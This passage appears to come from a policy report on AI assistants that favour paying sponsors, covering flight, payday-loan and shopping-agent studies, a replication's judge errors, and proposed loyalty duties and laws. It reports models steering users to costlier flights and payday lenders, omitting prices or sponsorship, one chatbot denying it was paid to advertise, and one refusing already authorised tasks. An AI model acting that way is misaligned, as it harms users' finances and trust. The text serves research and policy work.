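Grok promoted the sponsor most strongly but was also the most likely of these models to disclose the payment. Claude rarely described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it almost never told the customer why it had mentioned a flight at twice the price. A regulator who checked only for disclosure would rank Grok above Claude, although Claude's customers were less likely to get a sales pitch.

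The system prompt contained no instruction to disclose the sponsorship, and the customers did not ask about sponsors. A model may have omitted the sponsorship for that reason, so the result doesn't show that it intended to hide anything. The customer lacks the information whether or not the omission was intentional.

The researchers found no false statements about prices, stops or flight times, but some replies left out the price, which a check for factual errors would not have caught. GPT-3.5 left it out in 83–99% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, while the newer proprietary models rarely did.

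### Payday loans

The most serious test involved payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. A general assistant had instructions in its system prompt to promote two lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The users had urgent money problems. One was a few hundred dollars short on rent, another needed insulin for a younger brother, and a third had just gambled away their life savings.

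Wu and colleagues show results for ten models. Nine recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, recommended them in at most 1% of trials.

A payday loan could occasionally be the least bad choice for someone about to be evicted, but it is very hard to see why someone who has just lost everything gambling would need one. The prompt let the models leave out the lenders whenever promoting them would not help, so most models served the sponsor more than the instruction required.

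In a milder version, users asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a sponsor in 47% of its replies, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did, although it readily promoted the payday lenders, so a model's behaviour with one kind of sponsor is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

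### A replication with twelve models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models whose weights anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They rebuilt the software from the published description and at first got badly wrong results. Like the original study, theirs used another language model as a judge to classify the replies, and they traced the trouble to three errors:

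1. They had limited the judge to 64 tokens (words or parts of words). It spent them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%.
2. Some models put their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The software stored an empty reply, and the judge never saw the answer.
3. The judge read the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the customer, so models appeared to hide the sponsorship only 3% of the time, about a tenth of the proper figure.

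A company could make the same mistakes and publish a reassuring number in good faith. Outsiders would need its code and the models' replies to detect them.

The results also depend on which model judges the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini counted 71%. GPT-4o classified 33% of replies as having undisclosed sponsorship, and an open model only 5%. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to compare pairs of answers containing adverts. On average, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The figures on disclosure and favourable descriptions are therefore less certain than those on which flight a model chose.

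With the errors fixed, Maier and colleagues confirmed the main pattern. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to richer customers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

The payday figures may be too high, because the software counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against one. The researchers put this overcount below 2% after reading 30 replies, but that sample is too small to establish such a low rate.

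One of their comparisons with the original study also seems to mix two units. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found an α of 0.81 and reported that it was close to the original 0.86. Their figure is in log-odds, and the corresponding probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.81)) ≈ 0.69.

The original 0.86 appears to be a probability already. The same table gives Claude 4.5 Opus an α of 0.00 with extended thinking. If α were in log-odds, 0.00 would mean the model recommended the sponsored flight half the time, but it almost never did. The comparison should then be between 69% and 86%, a gap of 17 percentage points instead of the four or five reported in the replication. Even this comparison is rough, because the two teams scaled wealth differently.

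The finding about commissions held up better. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points. At a 10% commission, it recommended the flight to 10% of customers with $500, 70% of those with $5,000 and 88% of those with $200,000. Most of the increase came between $500 and $5,000, where customers became able to afford the ticket.

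### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues then tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Added request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
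| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table worked best, and a customer can do this without knowing whether the site has sponsors. It lowered GPT-4o's rate more than a line in the system prompt telling the model to act only for the customer, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

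But the table request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, that instruction alone worked almost as well, so the table may have contributed little. The researchers did not test a table without a rule for choosing. Such a test would be useful for purchases like a laptop or an insurance policy, where the cheapest product is often the wrong one.

The assistant could also see both flights. If a booking site's search tool never returned the cheaper flight, even a neutral table would leave it out. Someone short of rent money is unlikely to ask for a table of lenders, so the researchers think the model itself needs safety training on payday loans.

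### Whether people notice the adverts

Customers are more likely to ask for a comparison if they suspect something is wrong. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with 179 people and a chatbot that worked adverts into its answers. Participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or writing cover letters, and believed the study was about its personality. One group saw no adverts, another saw unlabelled adverts, and the third saw adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained one.

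About half of the people with the link didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. Most participants who were given answers with adverts noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions, and some took the advertisers' links for references. People rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than its answers without adverts.

A company that surveyed its users before they learned of the adverts would have got excellent ratings, but participants' opinions changed when the researchers brought up advertising. They called the practice manipulative and intrusive. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, and another found that it had praised the design service Canva in their cover letter.

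A larger label might help, but the e-book experiments suggest that it wouldn't be enough. Salvi and colleagues warned some readers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and put a "Sponsored" label beside those books. These readers were better at identifying the promoted books, but the share who chose one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant.

Labels may also affect where people want an advert to appear. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations, placed the same advert in four positions in each answer, and collected 18,576 human judgments of the results. People preferred unlabelled adverts late in the answer and labelled ones at the end, where they also said they would be most likely to click. This supports ChatGPT's practice of placing adverts below the answer, since labelled adverts don't have to interrupt it to get attention.

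Software might spot adverts that people miss. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on AI answers containing adverts that other models had inserted. They then changed the style of the adverts, as an advertiser might to avoid being blocked. Some were openly promotional, while others mentioned the product as one option among several. Detectors that located the advertised product in the text remained largely reliable. Simpler ones, which could run on a phone or laptop, often failed.

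An ad blocker of this kind could remove a sentence praising Canva, but it couldn't restore a cheaper flight that the assistant had left out, or tell whether a company had paid for a sincere-sounding recommendation.

### The objection that the models were only obeying

The View from the Wing travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the flight test mainly shows that models follow instructions, since the researchers asked for sponsored flights and got them. It also points out that a wealthy traveller may reasonably pay more for a better airline.

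The point about airlines is weak here, because the researchers chose the sponsors at random and described each flight's quality only by its times and stops. The point about obedience is much stronger. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, a test in which the system prompt names the sponsors provides little evidence about the ChatGPT app.

Obedience can't explain all the results, though. The same request produced sponsored recommendations in 28% of trials with one model and 83% with another. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it less often even when told to act only for the company. It is unclear why either model did this. A business that relies on one sentence in the system prompt to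 protect its customers should test that sentence's effect.

A firmer request may reduce the differences between models. Salvi and colleagues told five models outright to persuade readers to choose sponsored books, and found no significant differences between the models. One was Claude Opus 4.5, which had steered relatively little in the flight test. But the type of request may also matter, because promoting randomly chosen books did readers less obvious harm than doubling an air fare.

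Researchers can also study obedience by changing whom the assistant works for. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a stress test of AI shopping agents, Wadi and Ma did this in their own study of such agents. A shop's assistant that favours the shop's partners behaves much like its sales staff, but an agent sent to the shop by a customer would more clearly betray that customer by doing the same.

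An agent can also favour sponsors when nobody has instructed it to. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shopped on nine imitation marketplaces for users who had stated exactly what they wanted. Each task had one best product. One version of the marketplace was neutral, and the other promoted other products through sponsored placements, charges that appeared late, false urgency and similar techniques. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other.

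Sponsored placement was the most damaging technique for GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting. On the general shopping site, the model found the best product every time in the neutral version, but 63.3% of the time when the marketplace added sponsored placements. In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored placement near the top. Before the move, agents looked at that product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

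These results are a better guide to an agent that a customer sends to someone else's shop, because the customer's instructions were clear and the pressure came from the shop. They probably exaggerate the everyday risk, since the marketplace never promoted the best product and used all eight techniques at once. The main measure also counts a nearly perfect purchase as a failure, so it doesn't show how much money users would lose.

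The flight test is most relevant to the many businesses that build an assistant on another company's model and write their own system prompts. Such a business, for example a small travel site, may have made no promise about independent answers. WhatsApp's hidden notes to its support chatbot show that a company will sometimes write instructions against its users' interests. No public count exists of the businesses that ask their assistants to favour sponsors.

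Businesses that supply tools to assistants can do something similar. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the operators of nine tool servers had added 197 sponsored items to results, not counting affiliate links. That is a small number, but the operators could also change which other results the assistant received and in what order.

### Newer models

Most of these tests used models that their makers have since replaced. The newest models in the flight test included GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and the newest in the shopping test was GPT-5.6 Sol. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published sponsor tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

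Newer models may resist a marketplace's pressure better. On the general shopping site with all the techniques switched on and reasoning set to low, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose to 90%. But when Li and colleagues enlarged the catalogue to more than 2,000 products, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 50 attempts even with high reasoning, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages. It had succeeded in 90% of attempts in the neutral version.

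Making the agent write down the user's goal before browsing, and check its choice before buying, raised its success rate on the large catalogue from zero to 80%. A company can add such steps to its agent without waiting for a better model.

Models have improved less consistently at resisting sponsors named in the system prompt. In the flight test, the larger and newer Claude and Gemini models favoured customers more than their predecessors did, while those in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families tended to favour customers less. A business that moves its assistant to a newer model can't assume that its customers will get better advice.

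## Duties and checks proposed for AI assistants

Businesses can ask an assistant to favour sponsors, and newer models don't reliably refuse. Lawyers, legislators and researchers have therefore proposed rules for the companies involved, along with ways to check that they comply:

| Proposal | Who it would bind | Main rule | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty for AI agents | Companies that develop or run agents | No steering that materially harms the user | Courts and regulators |
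| AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill | Providers of agents that act on large platforms | No gain at the user's expense | The FTC and private certifiers |
| Loyalty contract | Companies that choose to offer one | Whatever the contract promises | Users, courts and anyone who runs the tests |
| Consumer Reports' principles | Makers of AI financial products, if they adopt them | The customer's financial interest comes first | Reviewers with access to company records |
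| Ad label in tool results | Businesses that run tools for assistants | Every paid item carries a label | The user's app and tool directories |
| Developers' own rules | Businesses that build on a model | No turning the model against users | Mainly the developer |

### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

In a brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) in August 2026, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a fiduciary duty for both the company that trains a model and the company that offers the agent to users. They don't place the duty on the software, which has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The companies would have four obligations:

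1. Disclose any referral fee, affiliate deal or other commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
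4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The third obligation would apply even when nobody loses money. A lawyer who trades shares using a client's secrets breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client is not harmed. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same rule to a company that mines its shopping agent's transactions for competitive intelligence.

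The second obligation is more open to dispute because of the word "materially". Many of the offers Trivago highlighted cost only slightly more than the cheapest. A court might call the difference immaterial to any one traveller, although it adds up over millions of bookings.

A human agent who chose a more expensive product because of a side deal would be breaking existing agency law. Genasci Smith and colleagues give two reasons why that law doesn't apply to AI companies. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the software can't owe the user anything. The company behind the software probably isn't the user's agent either, because the user would need direct control over what the company does. They conclude that Congress or a regulator would have to create a duty to the user.

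The proposed duty would cover only tasks that a user has delegated. It is modeled on the American pension law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with healthcare and finance, where many professionals already have such duties. An agent that books a flight would be covered if Congress extended the duty to travel. But someone short of rent who asks a chatbot for advice hasn't delegated a task, so the duty might not apply if the chatbot recommended a payday lender. Most models did so in Wu and colleagues' tests.

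Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), would apply fiduciary duties to more of these conversations and thinks courts could start now, without new legislation. A court would look at how a company markets and designs its assistant, how the assistant presents itself, and how people rely on it. If a chatbot introduced itself as a financial adviser, its company could take on a fiduciary duty that it couldn't disclaim in its terms of service.

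Courts may be less willing to impose fiduciary duties than Marks hopes. The UK Supreme Court refused to treat car dealers as fiduciaries partly because they had not promised to put customers first, and AI companies avoid making that promise. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Paying for a better plan generally did not change this.

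A duty to serve people's best interests could also make assistants overbearing. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) wants the duty to cover chatbots designed to act like advisers. If a user asks for tips on the best vape, Erickson would let the assistant answer and warn about the risks, and would have it refuse only requests for something illegal or highly unethical. A sensible doctor would do the same, but a company worried about lawsuits might refuse much more.

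### Information fiduciaries and shareholders

Lawyers were debating a similar duty years before ChatGPT. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed that companies holding people's personal data should owe them special duties, as doctors and lawyers do. Balkin wanted to protect privacy without violating the US Constitution's protection of free speech. The law can stop a lawyer from revealing a client's secrets, even though revealing them is speech.

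Khan and Pozen (2019) made the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argued that the duty would solve few of the problems with online platforms, and even those only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, weakening fiduciary law, or both. Suppose a social network earns more from adverts when people stay longer than is good for them. Loyalty to users would require its directors to give up revenue that belongs to shareholders. If the directors put shareholders first, the company would be called a fiduciary without having to be loyal to its users.

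In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) rejected the claim that the information fiduciary model conflicts with the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a statute protecting users would limit what they can do for shareholders, much as a pollution law does. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in healthcare and finance already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

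These replies deal with the legal conflict better than the financial one. Schwab's advisory firms were fiduciaries and still misled their clients. A fiduciary duty makes steering riskier for a company but leaves the extra commission in place. It can still help, as it did for American annuity buyers. Khan and Pozen also worried that the duty would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. A ban on commissions, such as Britain's for investment advice, removes the payment itself.

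Marks thinks Balkin's proposal failed because it targeted the wrong companies. A social network has no defined task to perform for its users, and they don't meaningfully delegate decisions to it. But someone who tells an agent to find and buy a dishwasher is delegating a decision, and has to trust the agent to make it well.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft bill on 29 June 2026 that would give AI agents new rights on large platforms and duties to their users. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would apply to platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. These platforms would have to let a user's chosen agent act on the same terms as the user, and could charge for heavy use only in proportion to their costs.

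Amazon would then find it harder to exclude other companies' shopping agents. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill is written for agents that enter through a separate interface. It doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

In return for access, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It could not use the user's data for advertising, and it would have to keep records that the user could ask to see. Users could not waive these duties, so consent to commissions buried in the terms of service would not release the agent from them.

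The June wording on self-dealing forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as the software. It may therefore not cover commissions, which would go to the company. The clauses on harm and reasonable expectations would probably cover most of the same conduct.

Companies would register their agents with the FTC and could vouch for themselves when registering. The FTC or a private certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days, and certification would create a presumption that the agent complied. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from a single agent company or platform. However, a certifier that got a third of its revenue from each of three agent companies would satisfy that rule while depending entirely on the industry it inspected.

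The FTC can currently seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of this kind of rule, and each affected user would count as a separate violation. If an agent knowingly overcharged 10,000 people by $50 each, the harm would be $500,000 and the maximum penalty would be over $500 million. Even a 1% chance of paying the maximum would make steering unprofitable, though real penalties are usually far lower.

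The Act would not cover an assistant that only gives advice, since it applies to software that a user has authorised to act on a large platform. It also doesn't settle who should bear the cost of errors like the one in Davis Wright Tremaine's example, where a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The cost could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider.

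Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July, and it went to the commerce committee. It appears to have gone no further by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so a senator would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November and plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), but it is unclear whether this will be one of them. The president could also veto it.

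### Adverts that only a model reads

Existing advertising rules are designed for adverts that people see. The FTC requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to label each advert and tell users who is behind it and why they are seeing it.

Suppose an assistant uses a shopping tool to search for kettles, and the tool returns five, with the first marked "Sponsored". The assistant recommends the first one to the user without mentioning the label. The tool has disclosed the payment only to the model, and Pouryousef and colleagues point out that whether the disclosure reaches anyone else in effect depends on the model. Article 26 is also written for platforms that present adverts on their own interfaces, which may not include a tool that sends text to another company's assistant.

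American endorsement guidelines require people who recommend products to disclose connections that could affect their credibility. In principle, the guidelines should cover an agent's recommendations, but Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how regulators would enforce them, especially when an agent buys something without consulting the user. The FTC cases on AI that they cite concerned false marketing, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims about its "AI lawyer", rather than hidden conflicts of interest.

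Pouryousef and colleagues propose an ad label that would bypass the model, with the user's app reading it from separate fields in the tool's results. These fields would give the advertiser, the link's destination, the reason for choosing the item and the commercial relationship behind it. In their census of public tools, adverts that already used separate fields gave an average of 3.0 of five recommended pieces of information, compared with 1.2 for adverts labelled in the running text. Part of the difference is automatic, because a separate field identifies the advert and sets it apart.

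The label would catch an assistant that drops the word "Sponsored" from its answer. The app could also expose some careless or dishonest tools by comparing what they declare with the links they return. About 42% of the advert links in the census contained a visible affiliate code. But the label can't reveal a cheaper kettle that the tool left out, or a payment that leaves no trace in the link. It also wouldn't help when an agent completes a purchase without showing the user any results. Many people might miss the label, as many participants did in Tang and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

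### Loyalty tests and company records

Greenwood proposes that companies promise loyalty in a contract, in testable terms. For instance, the contract would set spending limits and ban recommendations influenced by undisclosed commissions. Some legal software companies already accept a limited duty to the law firms they serve, because without it the firms could lose the confidentiality of their clients' documents. But a contract binds only the companies that offer one, and the least loyal companies have the least reason to do so.

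The accompanying *Loyal Agent Evals* has 47 scenarios. Automatic checks look for specific behaviour, such as giving the user a chance to confirm a purchase, and a language model judges the whole response. In April 2026 Greenwood tested GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, after telling it its duties. It passed the overall judgement in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. Its failures included refusing tasks the user had already authorised.

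The results provide almost no evidence about commissions. Only two consumer scenarios and one business scenario checked for conflicts of interest. The model passed all three, but a model that gave in to commissions half the time would also pass all three one time in eight. The model had also been told to be loyal, whereas Wu and colleagues' booking assistants had been told to favour sponsors. The tests can show whether a model follows a loyalty contract, but not what it does when a business wants the opposite.

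Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes a 2025 workshop's plans for independent audits and simulated marketplaces. An auditor could ask an agent to recommend a dishwasher, change which manufacturer pays a commission, and see whether the recommendation changes. This would catch an agent that favours whoever pays, unless the company had tuned it to behave well in tests, as Honey allegedly did with its browser extension. The test would also miss a bias learned in training.

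Finding that kind of bias requires access to the company's records. Consumer Reports' *Duty of Loyalty* asks companies that make AI financial products to document that they develop and fine-tune them mainly to improve customers' financial outcomes, rather than to increase engagement or revenue. It also asks them to list their conflicts of interest, disclose them when they matter to a decision, and fix any feature that systematically benefits the company at customers' expense. Schwab's automated adviser would have failed this standard. But the principles are voluntary, and a company could withhold its worst documents from a reviewer with no legal power to demand them.

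Even organisations that support loyalty to users evidently find it difficult to promise. Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' own user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users.

### What developers forbid

AI developers also set limits on businesses that build products with their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets a business restrict or customise the assistant but not turn it against its users. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should not manipulate them with tactics such as false urgency. A travel site could probably have Claude mention a partner airline first, but it clearly could not have Claude invent a deadline to sell the ticket.

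In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, barred them from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. That rule addresses OpenAI favouring its own products, but when a travel site asks its assistant to favour sponsors, the request comes from the product's developer, whose instructions generally rank above the user's.

Outsiders can test whether a model obeys such rules by giving it a disloyal system prompt and observing its response, as Wu and colleagues did. But they can't see the prompts that businesses actually use. The public learned about WhatsApp's instructions not to mention a regulator only because a bug exposed them. OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed to check these prompts because their computers process them, but they would lose a paying customer each time they cut off a business for breaking the rules. When a business downloads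 an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't see the prompts either.
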